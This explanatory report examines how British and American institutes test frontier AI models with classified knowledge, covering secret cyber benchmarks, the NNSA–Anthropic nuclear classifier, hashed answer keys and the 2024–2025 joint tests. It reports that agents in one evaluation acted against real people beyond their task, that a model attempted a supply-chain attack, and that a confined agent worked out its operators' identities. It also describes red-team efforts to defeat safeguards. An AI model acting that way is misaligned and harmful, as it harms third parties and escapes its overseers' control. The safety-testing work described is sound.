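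OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's earlier practice networks had no defensive software, so this result partly answers whether models could beat better defences.

The test gives only a partial answer. The network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The institute disclosed that a mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

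Because the institute published these flaws, outside specialists can judge how far to trust the result. They couldn't do this for a classified benchmark, where a similar set-up mistake might inflate every model's score until someone with a clearance noticed it.

The institute said in 2024 that it could not release all of its results because they "often contain sensitive material", which is not necessarily classified. It also said that its tests were not government safety certificates. When New York Times reporters watched the institute's staff trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

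### The security changes of October 2026

A test environment has to contain dangerous models as well as block outsiders. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software or services the victim relies on.

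AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after a first phase of changes, made with support from the NCSC. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments.

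The danger is greater in classified work, because an agent with internet access could leak secrets. Cutting the connection removes that route, but it also makes a cyber test less like a real attack. Even an isolated agent can learn a lot from its environment. In an experiment that AISI reported in April, an AI agent confined to one of the institute's test environments worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the environment held secret material, the agent's notes about it could be secret too, and only people with clearance could then read the record of the test.

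Better monitoring doesn't by itself make a system fit to hold classified information. That takes a separate security approval.

### The dispute over a secret threshold

American critics object mainly that nobody outside a small group can check the NSA's decisions. A developer can be told that its model is covered but not how close it was to the threshold, or whether a rival's similar model was treated the same way. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials. Smaller companies are worse off because they haven't seen the framework either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear Washington is quietly choosing who gets a head start.

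The public has even less information. An opinion column, Semafor's *View*, points out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety. The comparison is imperfect, since a published crash test doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But car buyers can at least see that every manufacturer faced the same test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis by Mingyan Liu, objects to the concentration of power. The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, and no qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, and the Semafor column suggests that an early look at new models could help with this work. That would give the agency some reason to set the threshold low, and outsiders can't tell whether it has done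 so.

The argument for secrecy is that publishing detailed benchmarks could help attackers judge or improve their own tools. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges this risk. The argument is persuasive for the test tasks, particularly if they are based on undisclosed software flaws or weaknesses in government networks. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of models' training data.

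The argument for secrecy is less persuasive for the threshold at which a model is covered. If the rule covered any model that can take over a defended company network unaided, an attacker who read it would learn little that AISI has not already published. Disclosing an exact pass mark is riskier, because a developer could tune a model to score just below it. Officials could avoid this by describing the threshold in words and keeping the number secret.

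The argument about attackers hardly applies to the voluntary framework, which is not classified, or to the choice of trusted partners. Companies may have good reason to keep some security arrangements private, such as where their models are stored, but this wouldn't justify withholding the definition of a national security risk or the qualifications a partner needs.

Liu proposes keeping the benchmark secret but letting more people check it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or parts of the non-profit MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would probably catch technical errors. It would do less to address a biased threshold, because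 the centres Liu names depend on government sponsors, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, amid allegations that the administration could use it to conceal manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The allegations are unproven. In general, US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold properly classified records. To withhold an unclassified document, they need another ground, such as protecting trade secrets, so outsiders have a better chance of seeing the framework than the benchmark.

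The Semafor column offers a less sinister explanation for the silence. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government may have little to hide, and publication might embarrass officials more than it would help attackers.

### What cleared legislators can and cannot do

Legislators can examine some of what the public can't. Members of Congress are eligible for classified information without a security clearance because of their office, but their staff need one. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the NSA. In a closed hearing, they could ask its director for the threshold, the list of models that crossed it and the reasons others did not. They could question developers separately and compare the answers. If the answers were unsatisfactory, Congress could cut the programme's funding or change the law.

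These powers have gaps. The executive controls the files and often limits the most sensitive ones to a few members of Congress. Other committees oversee Homeland Security, the Treasury and NIST, so no single committee supervises all the bodies that build the benchmark. Without technical help, few legislators or their staff could tell whether a cyber benchmark is sound. That help might come from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

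Members of Congress also can't freely tell voters what they find. Both chambers have procedures for releasing classified information against the executive's wishes, but they almost never use them. The conflicting accounts of Mythos's test on classified systems show that partial disclosure can leave the facts in dispute. Senator Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the more alarming account, but the evidence that could support it stayed secret.

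In Britain the equivalent body is the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament and are bound by the Official Secrets Act. It oversees GCHQ, including the NCSC. Ministers can refuse it some information, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports on national security grounds. The AI Security Institute answers questions from ordinary committees. De Zoete, for example, wrote to the chair of the business committee in September about the models his staff had been unable to test. That committee has no routine access to secret evidence. If the institute based a test on GCHQ intelligence, the business committee could question its director in public and the Intelligence and Security Committee could examine the intelligence, but neither would easily see the whole test.

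Some American legislators want to move the decision to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership. She told Nolan that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Under such a law, more committees could publicly question the people who set the threshold. The agency would still need the NSA's secrets to judge the most serious cyber risks, and it could publish those secrets only with the NSA's consent.

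## How can secret knowledge be used by people who are not cleared to see it?

A government agency can let outsiders act on a secret without showing it to them. It can give them a list of warning signs, a verdict on a model, or a harmless test that its experts have compared with the dangerous version. The outsiders have to trust the agency because they can't check its reasons, and what they receive may still reveal part of the secret. The fullest public record of such an exchange comes from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency.

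### How the NNSA shared its knowledge with Anthropic

Anthropic let the NNSA test its models because the correct answers to questions about nuclear weapons are secret. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic used its partnership with the cloud company Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. It believed the NNSA tests were the first time anyone had run a leading AI model in a top secret environment. Anthropic has dated its formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024, perhaps because the agreement came before the tests.

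Moving the model into a secret environment let testers use secret information, but the results were then inside that environment too. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, long enough to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic did not disclose its findings. In the system card for its Claude 4 models, a 2025 safety report, Anthropic wrote that the NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance" with it. The company did not run its own tests for nuclear risks.

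After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic did not name the level in its announcement, so the list may have been classified.

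The NNSA could share indicators more easily than answers because an indicator describes a suspicious question without revealing the answer. Indicators would still help someone trying to avoid detection, who could learn from them which questions not to ask.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. The NNSA could not share classified material for testing it, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of synthetic prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

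### What a test of 300 prompts can show

The classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms, so all its errors were concerning prompts it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the errors as benign conversations labelled harmful, but Axios later published a correction.

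Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts in each group, but the percentages imply it. The classifier mislabelled 3.8 per cent of the 300 prompts, and these made up 5.2 per cent of the concerning ones. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning. That is about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 benign ones.

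Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 80 prompts is (1 − *p*)^80, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 3.7 per cent. The test therefore can't exclude any rate below that at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. By a similar calculation, the true miss rate could be from about 3 to 9 per cent.

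The uncertainty about false alarms matters because concerning conversations are rare. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that users hold a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are concerning. The classifier catches about 95 of these. The number of innocent conversations it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
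|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | About 1 in 390 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | About half |

The published test result is consistent with all three rows. Anthropic would have needed to run about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to show, with the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01 per cent.

These calculations also assume that the test prompts resembled real conversations. Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" when it deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing the news. A second step called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. A company can tolerate many false alarms from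 a classifier if a good second step follows it.

The miss rate is harder to check in use, because nobody knows how many concerning conversations went unflagged. Anthropic did not say whether its published figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier. Reused prompts would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Anthropic did report that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of its own red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier. However, they were employees doing routine tests, and a real attacker might disguise the questions better.

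### Is the nuclear danger real?

Even a perfect classifier would achieve little if the model had nothing dangerous to reveal. Developers train their models largely on public text, which should not contain secret weapon designs, and no chatbot can supply the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Because the NNSA's findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever gave the agency's specialists a worrying answer. They have to rely mainly on Anthropic's word that the project was useful, and Anthropic benefits from looking responsible because it sells to governments.

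A 1976 case supports both sides of this dispute. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and how the government then classified his work. If a student could do this without AI, a chatbot may add little to the danger. But the government evidently thought the assembled public facts were worth keeping secret, and a language model can assemble public facts much faster than a student.

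Defenders of the work can also cite Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that models had moved substantially closer to posing real risks in the cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear fields. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, makes a more modest claim. Its preliminary research with nuclear security experts found that AI might accelerate existing threats to nuclear infrastructure, for example by making attacks easier to plan, rather than create new ones. The Forum also admits that it is unsure which safeguards developers should build.

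The public evidence justifies the classifier as a precaution that requires few resources. It does not show that Claude had dangerous nuclear knowledge, or that the NNSA's secrets made the classifier better than one built from open literature. The NNSA could check whether its secrets helped by testing both kinds of classifier on the same prompts and publishing the scores.

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The public may not see much of this. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, experts must review the group's material before release, because publications about nuclear threats can be hazardous.

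A political dispute then put the original partnership in doubt. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, but did not say what would happen to the nuclear tests.

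Anthropic can keep running a classifier it has already built, but only an agency with current classified information can use it to update the indicators. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that by July the company was recruiting its own analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harm.

### Lower-level summaries

The NNSA's list is an example of the most common way to move a finding out of a secret setting, a summary at a lower level of classification. An agency can also announce only whether a model passed, have cleared experts check a harmless proxy test, or publish an answer key in scrambled form. These methods expose different things:

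| Method | What the recipient learns | What can leak | What the recipient takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-level summary | What to watch for or change | Which subjects worry the agency | That the agency left out nothing important | In use |
| Bare pass or fail | One verdict on one model | The pass mark, after repeated attempts | The test and its marking | Provided for in the 2026 executive order |
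| Proxy test checked by cleared experts | Full results on a harmless task | A hint at which skills matter | That the harmless and dangerous tasks are alike | Proxies in use, but few public details of such checks |
| Scrambled answer key | Which of its answers are right | The questions, and any answer that someone can guess | That the experts' answers are correct | Proposed |

Intelligence agencies have long written reports in two versions. Cleared readers get the full text, and a wider group gets a shorter one that omits the source and sensitive details. In a report on an AI test, the full version might identify the step at which a model's help became dangerous, while the shorter one might tell the developer only to strengthen its safeguards on a broad subject.

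The developer can check only part of such a summary. Anthropic could see whether its classifier agreed with the NNSA's labels on the test prompts, but it could not tell whether an indicator was missing. An agency also has to consider what changes between versions might reveal. If its list covers twenty subjects one year and twenty-one the next, the new entry may show what the agency has just learned, even if the entry is harmless by itself.

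### What a bare result reveals

A bare pass or fail seems the safest thing to release, since it contains a single piece of information. One example is the NSA director's decision, under the June 2026 executive order, on whether a model is covered. By itself, the decision doesn't tell a developer what to change to bring the model back under the threshold.

A company can learn little from a pass on a secret test unless it knows the test's error rates. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is dangerous. If the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and passes 90 per cent of safe ones, a pass lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. If the test catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models and still passes 90 per cent of safe ones, a pass lowers the chance only to about 14 per cent. An agency could publish the error rates without revealing any questions,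 but to measure them it would need models that it already knew to be dangerous.

A developer can learn more from repeated pass-or-fail results than from a single one. Suppose the secret pass mark is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the developer can predict its models' scores from its own tests. It submits a model that should score 50, then one that should score 25 or 75, depending on whether the first passed, and so on. Each result halves the range, so seven are enough to find the mark. Real predictions would be less exact, but an agency still has reason to limit the number of attempts.

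Announcing the number of correct answers leaks more. A developer could submit answers, then resubmit them with one changed. If the total fell, the original answer was right.

### Proxy tests that cleared experts have checked

Outsiders can learn much more from a proxy test, because they can see the questions and study the errors. To check that the proxy resembles the dangerous task, cleared experts could run several models on both the proxy and a secret test, then announce only whether the two tests ranked the models in the same order. Outsiders would learn whether the proxy was useful without seeing the secret test. The NNSA did something related when it checked the labels on Anthropic's synthetic prompts.

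Without such a check, a proxy can be very hard to interpret. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card describes a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45 per cent, against 41 per cent for an earlier model, and SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10 per cent. That gap does not by itself show that the model was far better than an expert at designing biological weapons.

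Anthropic drew no such conclusion. It called the questions weak proxies and could not say what score would be dangerous. A model that did badly probably could not help with inventive weapons work, but a good score did not show that it could. Opus 4 scored 81 per cent when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question, but Anthropic preferred the average because a real attacker would not know which answer was right. Cleared experts might be able to say what score would be dangerous, although announcing it would reveal something about the weapons work behind it.

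### Scrambled answer keys

A hash function lets people check an answer against a secret one without storing the secret in readable form. It turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords, and *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes using them for tests on dangerous subjects.

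Under his protocol, several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes their answers and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor, who never sees the answers themselves. The auditor then sends each expert the others' questions. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers in the same way and return the hashes. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree, and publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and look for matches.

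Testers can't use a hash to identify an answer that is nearly right, because changing one letter of the answer changes the whole hash. Hashing therefore suits questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. Testers can't use it to judge whether a model gave sound advice about a long procedure, which is often what they most want to know.

An attacker can also guess the answer. For a yes-or-no question, hashing both possible answers reveals the right one. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash, set to allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. He also mixes the question into each hash, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

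The slow hash makes each guess take longer but does not stop a determined attacker. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, a single core needs about a week to try them all, but 1,000 rented cores need ten minutes. Bricman recognises that a language model can shorten the search further by ranking the guesses. If the right answer is among the model's first 100 suggestions, one core will find it in less than two hours.

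The readable questions may also draw attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman cites evidence that some terrorists became interested in biological weapons only after their enemies repeatedly said how simple such weapons were to make. He suggests adding less important questions to mislead attackers, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions are important, a model could score 90 per cent while getting all the important ones wrong.

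The protocol also does not force a developer to report its score honestly. Bricman hopes cryptographic proofs might one day show that a company ran a particular model on the published questions, but in 2023 he described the tools as at an early stage. There is no public record of either government using hashed answer keys in a classified test.

Hashed keys look particularly unpromising for nuclear secrets. A published hash lets anyone confirm a correct guess, and nuclear secrecy is meant in part to prevent such confirmation. Hashed keys would suit sensitive but unclassified chemistry or biology better.

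### Which methods could serve another government?

A company mainly needs to know what to fix. A foreign government may also want to decide whether to warn its own industries, restrict a model or do further tests, so it needs to know how serious the danger is and how good the evidence is. It may also have its own secret information to compare with the result, which a company usually lacks.

Lower-level summaries can serve both, but an agency has to approve each recipient separately. The NNSA's decision to share its indicators with an American company did not authorise anyone to send them to Britain. A finished safeguard may be easier to share than the indicators it is based on. If Anthropic let British testers use its classifier, they could measure how well it worked without seeing the indicators. But they could also work out some of the indicators by trying many slightly different prompts,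 so the NNSA would have reason to object.

A test result shared without the evidence behind it is more useful to a government that can run its own secret test. Suppose American experts pass a model and British experts, using different files, fail it. By sharing only these results, the two governments learn that their tests disagree and can decide whether to exchange more. If Britain had no test of its own, it would have to accept the American result, as a company does.

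Proxy tests are the most promising of these methods for joint work. Both countries can run the same questions and discuss every answer openly, while each asks its own cleared experts whether the proxy matches their secret records. Hashed keys have a narrower use. Two governments could compare hashes to check whether they hold the same answer, but each would have enough computing power to guess many of the other's answers.

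Developers can also share their own results with testers in both countries, but they can't pass on the secret details behind an NNSA verdict if they never received them. In its Claude 4 system card, Anthropic said it withheld some sensitive results on chemical, biological and nuclear risks from the public but gave its complete assessment to its outside pre-deployment testers. It had no specific chemical tests of its own and relied on both the British and American institutes for analysis of chemical risks. By May 2026 it was assessing chemical and biological weapons capabilities itself, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

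## What did the 2024 US–UK partnership agree, and what has been tested together?

The British and American institutes have had a written partnership since 1 April 2024. It allows them to share information only as far as their countries' laws and their contracts permit, and its published summary does not mention classified information. In late 2024 they tested two unreleased American models and jointly published the results, which contain nothing on nuclear weapons and almost nothing on chemical weapons.

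### What the memorandum provides for

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum of understanding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its key elements. Donelan gave MPs almost the same list two weeks later in her statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

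The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes. Small differences in set-up can change a score. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at a task and the other gives it one attempt at the same task, their results aren't comparable.

The partners also intend to carry out at least one joint test of a "publicly accessible model". Testers can generally examine such a model without a special agreement with its developer, so this was a realistic goal for an American institute that had not yet started work, according to *US UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements* (2024). In August 2024, separately from the partnership, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show the American institute major new models before release. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute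 planned to work with its British counterpart on recommendations to the two companies.

The clauses on research and staff are looser. The institutes intend to collaborate on technical research and to "explore" personnel exchanges, which doesn't oblige either to send anyone. The two governments also intend to seek similar partnerships with other countries and to work on international testing standards.

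The memorandum's clause on sharing information matters most for secret knowledge. According to the UK government, the institutes intend to share information on every part of their work, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". National laws include the rules on classified information, so the memorandum gave an American tester no new permission to tell a British colleague something learned from a secret file. Contracts include the developers' confidentiality terms. If a developer gave the American institute a model on condition that nobody else saw the results, the memorandum would not override that condition. The US government could also change what Britain receives by renegotiating its agreements with developers, without changing the memorandum.

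The memorandum probably isn't legally binding, so either side could stop cooperating without breaking a treaty. Every activity in the summary is something the partners "intend" to do, and the summary contains no penalties and no procedure for settling disputes. Governments commonly use memorandums of understanding for political commitments that they don't want a court to enforce. Such an agreement still gives officials a mandate to spend time and money on joint work.

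The summary has no provisions for classified information, such as a maximum classification level for exchanges between the institutes, clearance requirements or rules on secure storage. The full memorandum may contain such terms, and other agreements between the two countries may cover these exchanges. National security was part of the partnership's purpose. In the US Department of Commerce's announcement, Raimondo said the partnership would speed up work on risks to national security and society.

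### Why the comparison with GCHQ and the NSA can mislead

*US UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements* and The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* reported at the time that the two governments had modelled the partnership on the one between GCHQ and the NSA. Neither the British government's summary nor Donelan's statement to MPs makes this comparison.

It reasonably describes the working relationship the governments wanted, in which specialists on each side know one another, spend time in each other's offices and divide up the work. But it could also suggest that the institutes would share secrets as the intelligence agencies do. GCHQ and the NSA employ cleared staff, use secure networks and exchange intelligence under an agreement that dates from the 1940s. The institutes were new civilian bodies, and the public terms of their memorandum gave them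 no comparable channel.

The institutes also depend on private companies much more than the agencies do. When the NSA passes an intercepted message to GCHQ, the two governments can settle the terms between themselves, but both institutes need a developer's consent before they can test its unreleased model.

### Joint tests and parallel tests

In a strictly joint test, both institutes give the same model the same tasks and analyse the results together. In parallel tests, each institute uses its own tasks, and the two compare findings. Official announcements call both kinds of test "joint".

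The closest match to the joint test promised in the memorandum took place in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. According to NIST, they used three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. Technical experts met weekly to coordinate the tests and analysis. The institutes recognised that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but went ahead to learn how to run a test together. The exercise had little to do with weapons or cyber attacks.

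The better-known tests of 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, were mostly parallel. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests", and the trade publication MLex called them parallel in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). But the institutes worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, built their test agents to the same basic design, and published one technical report on each model.

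Parallel testing lets each government keep its secrets, but neither can use its own results to check the other's. If the American and British cyber scores differ, the model may be better at one set of challenges, or one institute may have made a mistake.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Both institutes had limited time to test each model before its release, and they gave the developer their initial findings during that time. The results for Claude became public on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it, and those for o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released it. OpenAI noted in its safety report on o1 that the institutes had tested the model, but did not include their results.

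The tests of Claude covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The tests of o1 covered the same fields except safeguards. In the table, the figure in brackets is the best score among the older models the institute tested for comparison.

| Field | Institute and test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
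| Cyber | UK: "apprentice" tasks, from a set of 47 challenges | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| AI development | US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK: mostly private tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK: mostly private tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Biology | US: public multiple-choice questions | Below human experts on most sets | About the same as the older models |
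| Safeguards | Both: attempts to get round refusals | Testers often succeeded | Not tested |

These scores are now of historical interest only. Models have since completed far harder cyber tests, including the British institute's hardened practice network.

In the cyber tests, the model received a set of tools and had to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A challenge counts as solved in the table's percentages if any of the model's ten attempts succeeded. This resembles an attack in which the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked and can keep trying.

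The American institute used Cybench, a public collection of challenges from hacking competitions, while the British institute combined 15 public challenges with 32 private ones. British testers also gave Claude hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it would need. It still could not finish the ones they describe in the report.

In biology, the American institute used five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Claude did worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings for either model, and the reports give no reason.

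### How much the numbers can show

Many of the differences between models amount to only a few tasks. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American cyber challenges, and the best older model solved 14. Claude led by 36 to 29 per cent on the British apprentice tasks, a difference of five tasks to four. The clearest difference was o1's lead of 18 to 14 on the American challenges. It solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that they all failed.

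The institutes used Claude again as a comparison model in the o1 tests, so its scores in the two reports can be compared. Its score on the British apprentice tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent within a month, while its score on the American AI development tasks fell from 57 per cent to no more than 49. The American institute had meanwhile changed the number of attempts and the time allowed for each. A change in the test can shift a score by eight points, so a gap of that size between two different models may not reflect a real difference in ability.

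The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is also inconsistent, giving o1's apprentice score as 46 per cent in a summary and 36 per cent in the detailed results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36 per cent. Outsiders could notice the discrepancy because the report was public.

The institutes said they had little time and spent much less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so the models may have been capable of more than the tests showed. They also said the early version of o1 had tool-use faults that the testers could only partly work around, and that it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. They called the findings preliminary and warned against using them to judge whether either model was safe to release.

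The British institute rates cyber tasks by the skill they require, from 0 for no skill to 6 for that of a well-resourced state. In the o1 tests, it had only two tasks at level 4, which requires a veteran expert, and none at levels 5 and 6. It said automated tests at those levels are hard to build because state attackers are so sophisticated and well resourced. Intelligence about foreign hackers would also be most useful at those levels.

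### Did secret knowledge enter the 2024 tests?

Some of the experts came from agencies that hold secret information. In the testing of o1, specialists from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA read records of what the models did and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the cyber challenges were. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Britain's Home Office advised on a private list of criminal requests used to test Claude's safeguards.

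Neither report states that any of these experts drew on classified information, and the American institute's cyber and biology questions were public. Secret knowledge could still plausibly improve an open test. For example, an NSA specialist who knows how foreign hackers work could say that a public challenge is unrealistic without explaining why.

Neither published report has a section on chemical or nuclear capabilities. In the full report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) mention chemical weapons only when discussing safeguards. The British institute tested whether Claude would comply with harmful requests from a public collection, which included a category on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. It did not record whether the answers were accurate, so the results do not show how much Claude knew about such weapons. The American institute acknowledged that its biology test also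 left out weapons knowledge and suggested further tests to cover it.

The 2024 reports leave out some of the governments' testing, including work on chemical risks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had worked with the American institute for more than a year on evaluations of "cyber, chemical-biological, and other national security-relevant domains". Anthropic relied on both institutes for analysis of chemical risks from its Claude 4 models.

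### Testing of agents and safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for months at a time and helped them fix weaknesses, often before release. The institutes published few scores, and most of what is known about the work comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting it as a success.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate projects. In one, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system was built, and attacked the released version in July. It found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then developed an attack that worked about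 half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

From May, the British institute tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's staff unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The testers looked for "universal" methods, each of which gets round the safeguards for many harmful requests. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its monitoring systems. The two teams met about once a week.

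OpenAI relayed the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers could still defeat the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. That is good evidence of improvement. The testers also had inside information that a real attacker would lack.

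Anthropic's work was closer to a joint test, because both institutes examined the same safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), each institute had its own agreement with the company and tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block attempts to bypass a model's refusals. Anthropic gave the testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses, and real-time classifier scores. Anthropic fixed individual weaknesses, but one discovery led it to redesign the structure of its safeguards because a narrower fix would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic did not specify which institute made which discoveries.

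The governments described the work as more unified than the companies did. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) states that CAISI completed its evaluations "in partnership with" UK AISI. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI welcomed a "successful collaboration with CAISI". None of these accounts explains how the institutes divided the work or what they told each other about it. For OpenAI, at least, the published details are consistent with the institutes running two parallel projects.

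None of the accounts mentions classified information. The British testers received confidential details of the safeguards directly from the companies.

### What survived the changes of name

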